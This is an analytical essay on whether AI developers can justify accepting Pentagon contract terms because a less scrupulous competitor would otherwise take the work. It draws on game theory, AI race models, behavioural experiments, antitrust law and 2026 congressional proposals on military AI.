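Suppose A thinks the chance that B will hold is q. Holding then gives A an average of 3q, and yielding gives it 2q + 1 × (1 − q), which is 1 + q. Holding is better if 3q is more than 1 + q, so A should hold if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to hold. B faces the same choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone.

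If the payoff for yielding alone rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because the winner can expect a large and lasting business, yielding gives A an average of 4q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. That is 1 more than the 3q A gets by not yielding, whatever B does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers yield and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

Assurance helps in the first game because A wants to hold if B does. B can publish its red lines, or show that it has turned down a contract that crossed them. A has reason to believe B, because if B expects A to hold, B gets 3 by holding and only 2 by yielding. In the second game, good evidence that B will hold only shows A that it can get 4 by yielding. B knows this, so it has no reason to trust A's promises. Only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a penalty of more than 1 for yielding.

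Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the general form of this game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They were writing about companies that skimp on safety to develop AI faster, but the same comparison works for contract terms. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust (q in this game), and the other four are changes to the payoffs that each lower the trust a developer needs before holding makes sense.

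| Change to the first game | Askell and colleagues' term | Confidence needed that the other holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Both hold: 3 becomes 4 | Shared upside | 33% |
| Holding alone: 0 becomes 0.5 | Low exposure | 33% |
| Yielding alone: 2 becomes 1 | Low advantage | 33% |
| Both yield: 1 becomes 0.5 | Shared downside | 33% |
| Holding alone: 0 becomes −2 | The reverse of low exposure | 75% |

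The last row resembles Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation, which made holding alone much worse than losing a contract. A developer that thought its competitors were 60 per cent likely to hold would have held before the designation and should yield after it, even if its estimate hasn't changed.

Askell and colleagues think that modeling the problem as a one-off game makes it look harder than it is. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust early and punish each other for breaking it. AI developers also do this, since contracts come up for renewal and new models need new approvals. But it is hard to see how one developer could punish another for dropping its red lines. Dropping its own in return would mostly hurt the people those red lines protect.

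### With more developers, one is enough

If five developers each have a 90 per cent chance of holding to their limits, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each developer would need about a 98 per cent chance of holding to its limits.

| Developers | Chance that all hold | Chance that all of one firm's competitors hold |
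|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 | 43% | 48% |

The right-hand column gives the chance that all of a firm's competitors refuse, which is the relevant q when any one of them can replace it. With five developers, q is above the 50 per cent needed in the first game. With eight, it is just below, so even a firm that is 90 per cent confident in each competitor's refusal should yield.

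Developers don't decide independently. They read the same news and negotiate with the same officials, and some of their staff have worked at several of the firms. If their decisions tend to go the same way, all five will refuse more often than 59 per cent of the time, but when one accepts, the others are more likely to accept too. The calculation also assumes that every firm's model is good enough to replace the others.

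The developers in these games care at least partly about themselves. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even if everyone wants only what is best for the public. Several agents can each start a project without the others' consent, and each does so if it estimates that the project's value is positive. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors, so a harmful project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic agent overestimates its value by enough. In the paper's example, the true value is −1 and typical errors are about 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four agents would do so about half the time.

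The replacement argument makes this curse worse. Suppose four developers each consider whether an AI surveillance system would do more good than harm. Three correctly decide that it would do more harm, but the fourth misjudges it and signs the contract. The other three now know that the system will exist whatever they do. If they accept the replacement argument, they may sign as well, and all four would then be supplying a system that three of them had correctly judged harmful.

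Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent should imagine being the only one in favour of a project and ask how good the project is likely to be in that case. In a version of their example where the project is as likely to be good as bad, each of two agents should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at 0.54 or more. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. A developer about to sign a contract its competitors have refused should therefore treat their refusals as evidence that it has misjudged the work. Agents who correct for the unilateralist's curse in this way suffer much less from it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, likewise calls it a mistake to think that the curse applies to agents in general.

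The curse can also work in the other direction. If a project needs everybody's help, the most pessimistic participant can block it. A military AI system often needs a cloud company, a software company and a model developer, and any of them could block a useful defensive system by misjudging it. The Pentagon's supporters could fairly say that a hard-to-replace developer should worry about this mistake too.

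In this model, the project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, so the model fits the no-difference version of the replacement argument better than the lesser-harm version. But the lesser-harm version has a similar problem. If several developers compare their own care with their competitors', the first to sign is likely to be the one that most overrates its own limits or most underrates the others'.

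### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same trap in the race to build powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and the team with the highest score, capability minus precautions, builds the first powerful AI. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. The teams also feel some degree of enmity towards each other. At an enmity of 1, a competitor's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

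If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each team's level of precautions is μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each take half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, rising to 80 per cent with five teams. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and there is no disaster, but five teams still have a 60 per cent chance of one.

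The lesser-harm version of the argument has a similar effect to enmity in the model. A developer that accepts it believes that a competitor's success would be much worse than its own, so it will give up more of its limits to win the contract. Believing that competitors are careless can therefore make a developer more careless. But the model probably understates the problem for military contracts. It assumes that a reckless winner suffers from the disaster too, which gives every team a reason for caution. When an agency uses AI to watch its own citizens, most of the harm falls on those citizens rather than on the developer.

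Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger, which occurs when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also considered their opponent's earlier actions. A developer with a weaker model may similarly try to win contracts by accepting looser terms. xAI's early acceptance fits this, although a single case proves little.

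*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed over time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the model predicts only racing. If it is high, the firms restrain themselves out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what the firms expect from each other, as in the stag hunt.

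Contracts for contested uses look like the low-risk case, at least for firms that care only about profit. A surveillance scandal might cost a developer some customers, but it is unlikely to put the whole industry out of business. Self-interest may therefore do more to slow the race for dangerous capabilities than to protect a red line on surveillance. Fudenberg and Koh deliberately leave out any concern firms might have about harm to society for its own sake, and note that such concern would make restraint easier.

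The two models seem to have conflicting implications about secrecy. In the earlier one, more information about capabilities usually increases the danger, because a team that knows a competitor is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. In the newer one, firms find restraint harder if they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before the other responds. Military contracts are more like the newer model, because developers negotiate with the Pentagon repeatedly, much of what they agree is secret, and a firm that has kept its limits may not find out for months that a competitor has loosened its own.

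More competition has drawbacks in other models too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Each supplier that the Pentagon adds likewise makes it harder for the others to keep their limits.

### People who know they are replaceable

These models assume that people respond to the thought that someone else will do it anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with real mice. Participants could take 10 euros and let a mouse die, or take nothing and save it. When they decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. Other participants decided in groups of eight, each with eight mice, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. In these groups 58.6 per cent took it, and every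 mouse in every group died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been gassed, as the participants learned afterwards.)

Participants in the groups underestimated how replaceable they were. About half put the chance that all seven others would refuse at more than 10 per cent, but based on people's actual choices it was about 0.2 per cent. Falk and colleagues expect that, with more experience, nearly everybody who judges by consequences would take the money. They also ran a version that replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer, and in it some groups decided one after another. Once somebody in those groups had taken the money, hardly anyone who chose later refused it.

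A market makes the effect stronger. In the experiment reported in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024), participants earned money from trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. When every trader could serve the whole market, so that nobody could stop a trade by staying out, 83 per cent attempted trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. In two markets where individual traders could still prevent some trades, only 16 and 32 per cent attempted such trades. Traders thought trading was about equally inappropriate in all the markets, so the difference in behaviour did not reflect a difference in moral views.

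Ziegler and colleagues ran two further tests that bear directly on AI developers. In the first, they put people with middling moral preferences together and told them that the others were like themselves. The market did just as much harm as before, so the harm did not depend on an unscrupulous trader. In the second, they showed some participants selected results from earlier sessions, which led them to believe that more of the others were trading. Those participants then traded more themselves. This is the loop described at the start of this section, in which a forecast of other people's behaviour helps to produce it.

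Students playing for small sums are very different from company boards. The replacement was also no worse than the person who refused in either experiment, so the results are evidence about the no-difference version of the argument. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) studied the same excuse and found results consistent with the idea that a clear social norm can restrain it. AI companies have no such norm yet for military work, as some people consider refusing a duty and others consider it disloyal.

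### What the developers stand to gain

Whether developers are playing the first game or the second depends largely on what a firm gains by yielding alone. The contracts are small. Each of the July 2025 contracts has a ceiling of $200 million, which the Pentagon need not spend in full. Spread over two years, that is at most $100 million a year, or about half of one per cent of the $20 billion in revenue that OpenAI reported in early 2026. OpenAI's classified deal was worth less than a thousandth of its revenue, and its head of national security partnerships called the deal "definitely not worth the cost of a PR blowup", Slashdot reported.

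The prize could be much larger than the price of a first contract, as it was for Palantir on Project Maven. Investors' sudden interest in small defence companies after Anthropic's refusal suggests that they thought so too. If the first contract were the whole prize, a developer that yielded alone would earn little, and assurance that the others would keep to their limits might be enough to keep each developer to its own.

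Punishment can cost a firm far more than losing a contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which would be at least ten times the ceiling of its 2025 contract. Asked in the question session whether he was worried that OpenAI might receive the same label in a later dispute over what is legal, Altman answered, "Yes, I am," though he said the company would take on that fight if it had to. A developer that depends on investors to pay for its data centres is probably even less willing to fight. So a firm may sign mainly to avoid punishment, but find the replacement argument a more attractive reason to give its staff.

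Some customers put pressure on developers not to take such contracts. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which uses estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT on 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI's deal, were 295 per cent higher than the day before. Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged 200 per cent more than in the previous month. One-star reviews rose by 775 per cent in a day. Claude reached the top of the US Apple App Store, and on 2 March its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

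OpenAI lost far fewer users than these percentages might suggest. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were about 2 per cent below the previous week, and worldwide they rose by 3 per cent on the Monday after the deal. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Customers can reduce what a developer loses by refusing alone and what it gains by giving in alone. But a few days of bad reviews are unlikely to outweigh billions of dollars in lost business, and most people who uninstall an app never learn what is in the next contract.

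### Do firms think too badly of their competitors?

A developer that wants to sign has an interest in believing that its competitors are careless. *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) found such a bias in a laboratory game. One player could take tokens from another, who could secretly accept a side payment that reduced the total for both. Players whom the researchers allowed to take more did so, and were also more likely to believe that the other player had accepted the payment. This held even when they could win a prize for guessing correctly.

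Later research casts doubt on the finding. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated the study with more participants and a slightly different design and did not find the effect. If anything, the bias went the other way. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020) examined three datasets, including the original, and found no evidence that people think worse of others than the facts justify. They did find that people who gain more from a cynical view think less favourably of others than people who gain less. On this evidence, a developer's interest in the contract may lower its opinion of its competitors without making that opinion wrong.

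Companies may still be more prone to this bias than people in a laboratory, who have no colleagues to encourage them. The managers who want a contract often prepare the case for it, and they hear about competitors partly from a customer who wants them to sign. Nobody has tested whether AI developers misjudge each other in this way. But the argument can be self-fulfilling even without bias. In the example at the start of this section, each developer correctly predicted what the other would do, and both still did work that each would have refused if it had expected the other to refuse.

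Outsiders also contribute to these expectations. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit "can be self-fulfilling". A journalist or official who says every AI company will eventually accept any terms gives each company another reason to accept them.

### If the outcome really is fixed

A developer can accept everything in this section and still say that it doesn't help with today's decision. If its competitors have already signed and nothing will change their minds, q is zero. The developer then gets 0 by holding and 1 by yielding, in both games. All the developers together would do better by refusing, but no single developer can refuse on behalf of the others. Parfit's later view, which takes everyone else's behaviour as given, supports this reply, and the reply is a good one whenever the outcome is truly fixed.

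Outcomes are fixed less often than the reply assumes. When Anthropic refused, OpenAI had not yet signed, and a competitor that has signed one contract can refuse the next. A developer could check whether an outcome is fixed by asking whether its competitors would still have signed if they had expected it to refuse. If they signed because they expected the developer to sign, its own reputation for giving way helped fix the outcome.

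Even when the outcome is fixed, the difference between a payoff of 0 and a payoff of 1 is mainly the developer's own revenue and good relations with the government, unless the developer's limits would make the work less harmful.

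## Could joint refusal or law remove the less scrupulous supplier?

The replacement argument only works if some competitor is free to accept the work. Developers could change that by all refusing the same uses. Congress could change it by forbidding the military to use AI in those ways, and then it would matter much less which company supplied the model. People tried both approaches in 2026.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

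On 26 February, the day Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI were collecting signatures for an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get their employers to agree to what Anthropic had refused by making each company afraid the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together". According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed by that evening. The total later grew to nearly 900.

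Even 900 people are less than half of one per cent of the two workforces, since Google's parent company alone employed nearly 200,000. But few of those employees build frontier models, and those who do are hard to replace, so the signatories may have had more influence than such a small share of staff usually would.

Their employers did not act together. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon the next day, and Google followed two months later on reportedly looser terms. OpenAI added its language on domestic surveillance after some of its staff protested, so employees may have improved the contract even though they didn't prevent it.

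The signatories were probably wrong that the Pentagon's strategy depends on ignorance of where others stand. Altman knew Anthropic's red lines and said OpenAI shared them, but OpenAI signed anyway. Such knowledge helps in the stag hunt described earlier, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company does best by signing whether or not its competitors do. To stop such a company, employees would have to reduce what it gains by signing, for example by credibly threatening to resign.

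### Antitrust law

An agreement between the companies would bind them more firmly than a letter from their staff, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. had organized an illegal boycott by refusing new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers had argued that better pay would mean better representation for their clients. Developers that jointly refused the Pentagon's terms would also be competitors withholding a service from a government until it offered a better deal.

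The developers could reply that they wanted limits on harmful uses, whereas the lawyers wanted money. A 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, suggests that this defence might fail. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that the cheapest bidders would do dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The replacement argument rests on a similar fear, that the customer will choose the least careful supplier.

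Each developer may still refuse on its own and publish its red lines, which a competitor can read and independently adopt. Private talks about which terms each company would accept are much riskier, and antitrust law reportedly kept OpenAI from comparing terms with Anthropic. The government also has an unusual advantage in an antitrust dispute, because it is the customer, its Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it can sue for three times its losses from an illegal agreement.

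An article in Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, calls antitrust fears "a central factor" that deters AI developers from working together on security risks, alongside competitive pressure and personal rivalries. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a partial remedy. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) concerns how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. In a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), a software industry representative said the bill would let companies work together on threats from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and foreign adversaries. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI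 companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. But permission to share information about security risks would probably not let companies agree to refuse a customer's terms.

Companies have more freedom to act together when they deal with legislators and courts. Under a doctrine that the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, competitors may jointly lobby for a law or support a lawsuit, even if they hope to restrict competition. Podcast host Wiblin (2026) said in March that OpenAI and Microsoft had both supported Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply-chain risk. So developers that can't safely agree to refuse surveillance work could still jointly ask Congress to forbid it.

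### Who could break a joint refusal?

Even if today's frontier developers made a legal agreement not to supply the Pentagon, it might still find a supplier. New companies could take over narrow tasks, and the Pentagon could use open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone download and run them. Developers can't take these models back after publishing them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, pointed out that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models.

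Sanders and Schneier thought the leading models were nearly interchangeable, since users preferred the best one to a lower-ranked competitor only about six times in ten. The Pentagon's slow move off Claude suggests that replacing a model is harder than this implies. An open-weight model might be poor at finding unknown software flaws but good enough to match purchased location records with names and addresses. A joint refusal would therefore do least to prevent surveillance that needs only a modest model.

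The government can also punish suppliers or try to compel them. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both, and Sanders and Schneier call the two threats incompatible, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as essential. They say the Defense Production Act might let the government remove limits from Anthropic's contract, or perhaps even make the company alter its models. The Pentagon loses little by designating one developer a supply chain risk if others can replace it. If every frontier developer refused, designating them all would deprive the Pentagon of the models it wanted, so it would have more reason to try to compel them.

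Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks a clash of this kind is unavoidable. He argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, no government will let a private company decide how to use it, so Anthropic had to submit or the government would try to destroy it. Wiblin replies that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful people will do to telling others to accept it. He adds that a government with Thompson's worry would have made rules for the whole industry, whereas this one punished a single company and offered its competitors looser terms. That is a good reply about Anthropic's case, but a refusal by the whole industry might give the government the worry Thompson describes.

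### The same terms for every lab

OpenAI took a different approach and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the terms of OpenAI's contract. This avoids the antitrust problem, because the customer sets the terms and the competitors don't have to agree on anything. They also don't have to trust each other. Wiblin says the Pentagon accepted conditions for ending OpenAI's contract that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier, which was some reason to think it could be flexible.

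But even if the Pentagon offers every developer OpenAI's limits, a less careful developer can still sign without them. Equal terms help a developer that wants limits and would otherwise get worse ones than OpenAI. To restrain a developer that wants none, the Pentagon would have to promise not to buy AI from anyone on looser terms, and it evidently made no such promise before it signed with Google. Even if it had, a later Defense Secretary could have withdrawn it.

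### What Pentagon policy already requires

The Pentagon has limited its own use of autonomous weapons since 2012 through Directive 3000.09, which defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. They must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they must pass realistic tests. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

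None of this bans autonomous weapons. The directive exempts some systems from the senior review, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks while an operator supervises them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since the 1980s, can shoot down incoming missiles by itself. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, because it is the Pentagon's own policy.

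Such a rule matters to the replacement argument because it applies to the military whichever company made the weapon's software. If the directive requires a test, the Pentagon can't avoid it by buying from xAI instead of Anthropic. But officials can decide that very little human judgement is "appropriate", and a supplier with looser limits will be more willing to help them.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

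In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy law. Legislators like to add their proposals to this law because Congress almost always passes it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement but says more about what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate data and record how it selected its targets.

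The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law, add standards for testing, and create a database of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, a use Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed to ban. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that systems work against opponents who adapt to them. The Pentagon's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two thirds, so the office might have too few people to do this.

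Most of this text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Large parts also came from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. A bill that Coons published (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require that operators can switch off a system that shows "unintended or illegal behavior". That wording closely follows an AI ethics principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020, but adds "illegal".

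These rules would not enforce either of Anthropic's red lines. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. A company could still supply a weapon that attacks people without a human decision, if the Pentagon had tested it and an operator could stop it. On domestic surveillance, the committee's text was less specific than other Democrats' bills. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, July 2026) also concluded that important gaps remained in Congress's efforts to protect civilians.

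The House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Anthropic had allowed this use. Legislators were worried about AI that draws up lists of targets, even if people make the final decision. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the extension would be a "big change". It would cover work like Claude's part in choosing targets in Iran, where a more careful supplier's red lines made no difference.

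Some proposals address suppliers directly. In the U.S. Congress, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act defines the contracts it covers broadly enough to include training, fine-tuning, hosting and integrating a model for the Pentagon, so it would cover a company that only installs someone else's open-weight model. A bipartisan Senate bill in October was milder. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but that its guidance for them would be voluntary.

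### The December text

On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to include "robust guardrails" in the defence bill. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the committee's June draft and the version the House had passed on 22 July. The House and Senate had yet to approve it.

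The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover weapons purchases and research. They include standards for autonomous systems that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a pilot programme on data security for AI. Neither title has a section on human judgement over the use of force or on nuclear launch decisions.

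The negotiators may still have kept those rules, because such rules usually belong in a later part of the bill. The House Armed Services Committee, for example, put its update of the policy on autonomous systems in section 1513 of its draft. The first two titles therefore don't show whether the Senate's framework or the House's rule on mission planning survived, and a developer can't yet treat either as a limit on its competitors. Directive 3000.09 remains in force in the meantime.

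### Did Anthropic's refusal bring the matter to Congress?

The order of events suggests it helped. A week after Anthropic received its designation letter, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Schiff was writing a bill on AI in warfare and surveillance, the two subjects of Anthropic's red lines, and hoped to attach it to the defence bill. Several more bills followed in early June, and the Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June.

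But legislators were interested in military AI before the dispute. In 2023, members of both parties tried to ban AI from nuclear launch decisions. The defence act from the year before the dispute included a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable parts. The war with Iran, which began two days after the refusal, gave Congress another reason to act. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), thought legislators were responding to fears that autonomous systems might kill civilians with no human clearly responsible.

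Congress was also quarrelling with the Pentagon over many other issues. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, mentions the war and the dismissal of senior officers, and sees both chambers' bills as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy. So the committee might have adopted some AI rules even if Anthropic had signed.

The Senate draft also suggests that the refusal had a limited role. It has more on human control of weapons, where Congress could build on an existing directive, than on domestic surveillance, where Anthropic had pointed out a gap in the law. The refusal very probably influenced Schiff's bill and its timing, but the evidence that it changed the committee's text is much weaker.

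Even a small influence on legislation could affect the result of the first section's test. In the example there, signing leads to 70 units of harm and refusing to 90. If a law would prevent 400 units of harm by all suppliers over many years, a refusal that made it 5 percentage points more likely would prevent an expected 20 units, making the two choices equal. The 400 units and the 5 points are invented. A company could also lobby for the law while supplying the military, so only the extra influence it gains by refusing counts in favour of refusal.

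### Who should set the limits?

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, thinks companies shouldn't set such limits at all. Wiblin quotes him as saying the question is whether "elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. Luckey argues that even a simple condition, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that writes the condition into its contract may give its unelected managers a say in these decisions.

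Wiblin accepts that this is a real problem for the Pentagon and that it could reasonably end the contract and find an easier supplier. But he thinks Luckey uses "believe in democracy" for two different ideas. People can believe that elected leaders should control the military without believing that every company must do whatever those leaders want. He thinks a democracy has to let people refuse work they oppose without facing crushing retaliation.

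Wiblin adds that a wise Defense Secretary might welcome limits in a contract because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies that restrict military use of AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll shows that Anthropic's position was popular, but that doesn't settle Luckey's question of who has the authority to decide. Voters who want such restrictions can elect legislators to impose them.

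Sanders and Schneier agree with Luckey on more points than Wiblin does. They think the Pentagon can reasonably demand products that meet its needs, and point out that tanks and hand grenades don't come with ethical guardrails. They admire Amodei's stand but call it "primarily posturing", since Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it took the Pentagon's money. But unlike Luckey, they conclude that Congress should restrict any Pentagon uses of AI that the public finds unacceptable, and give companies better legal protection when they sell to the government.

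Luckey's objection is weak against a single company that refuses to sell, because the government can buy elsewhere. It is stronger against a company that sells and then wants to interpret its own conditions. It would be strongest against a joint refusal that removed the less scrupulous supplier, because a few companies would then have prevented a lawful military policy that elected leaders wanted.

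A law avoids this difficulty because elected legislators would set the limit, so someone who thinks companies should defer to democratic government has no reason to object. It would also narrow every contract for "any lawful use" without renegotiation. If Congress barred the Pentagon from searching purchased location data for Americans without a warrant, such searches would no longer be a lawful use of any model the Pentagon buys.

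Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, accused some of Anthropic's defenders of hypocrisy because they had wanted the government to control AI. Wiblin answers that someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. Similarly, people can want Congress to regulate military AI and still oppose an official who uses his power over contracts to remove a supplier's limits.

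### What a legal limit would do to the argument

In an earlier example, uses beyond the red lines cause 20 of the replacement supplier's 100 units of harm, and the careful firm's limits stop half of that 20. Suppose Congress bans these uses, and the firm's limits stop half of whatever harm the law misses. If a replacement is certain and immediate, signing prevents less harm as the law gets stronger.

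| Harm the law prevents | Harm by the replacement | Harm by the careful firm | Harm that signing avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

In the last row, the lesser-harm version of the replacement argument no longer applies to these uses, because the Pentagon can't legally get them from either firm. The law also prevents twice as much harm as the careful firm's limits did alone. A developer that objected only to these uses might now be happy to sign, and could justify signing without mentioning its competitors.

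A real law would work less well than the one in the last row. Pentagon lawyers would interpret it, often in secret, so a firm that insists on a strict reading might still do some good. The defence bill's rules apply mainly to the Pentagon, so an immigration or police agency might remain free to buy surveillance that the military could not. A developer with a more accurate model could still make a lesser-harm argument for doing the work that remained legal.

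### Buyers that American law doesn't reach

If Congress limits how the Pentagon uses AI, the limit applies to any model the Pentagon uses, including models from foreign companies and models it downloads for free. But Congress can't set the same limit for other governments. If an American developer refuses to help a foreign police force track protesters, a company in a third country may take the work, and the limit on the Pentagon does not weaken the replacement argument in that case.

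Congress could forbid all American companies to sell such systems abroad. That would still leave foreign suppliers, and the sanctions on Russia suggest that they could take over much of the trade. An export rule shared by most of the countries with good AI companies would work better, but published open-weight models would remain available to everyone.

Foreign governments could also weaken an American law indirectly. If an adversary seemed to be winning a war by using fully autonomous weapons, Congress would come under pressure to relax the law's limits.
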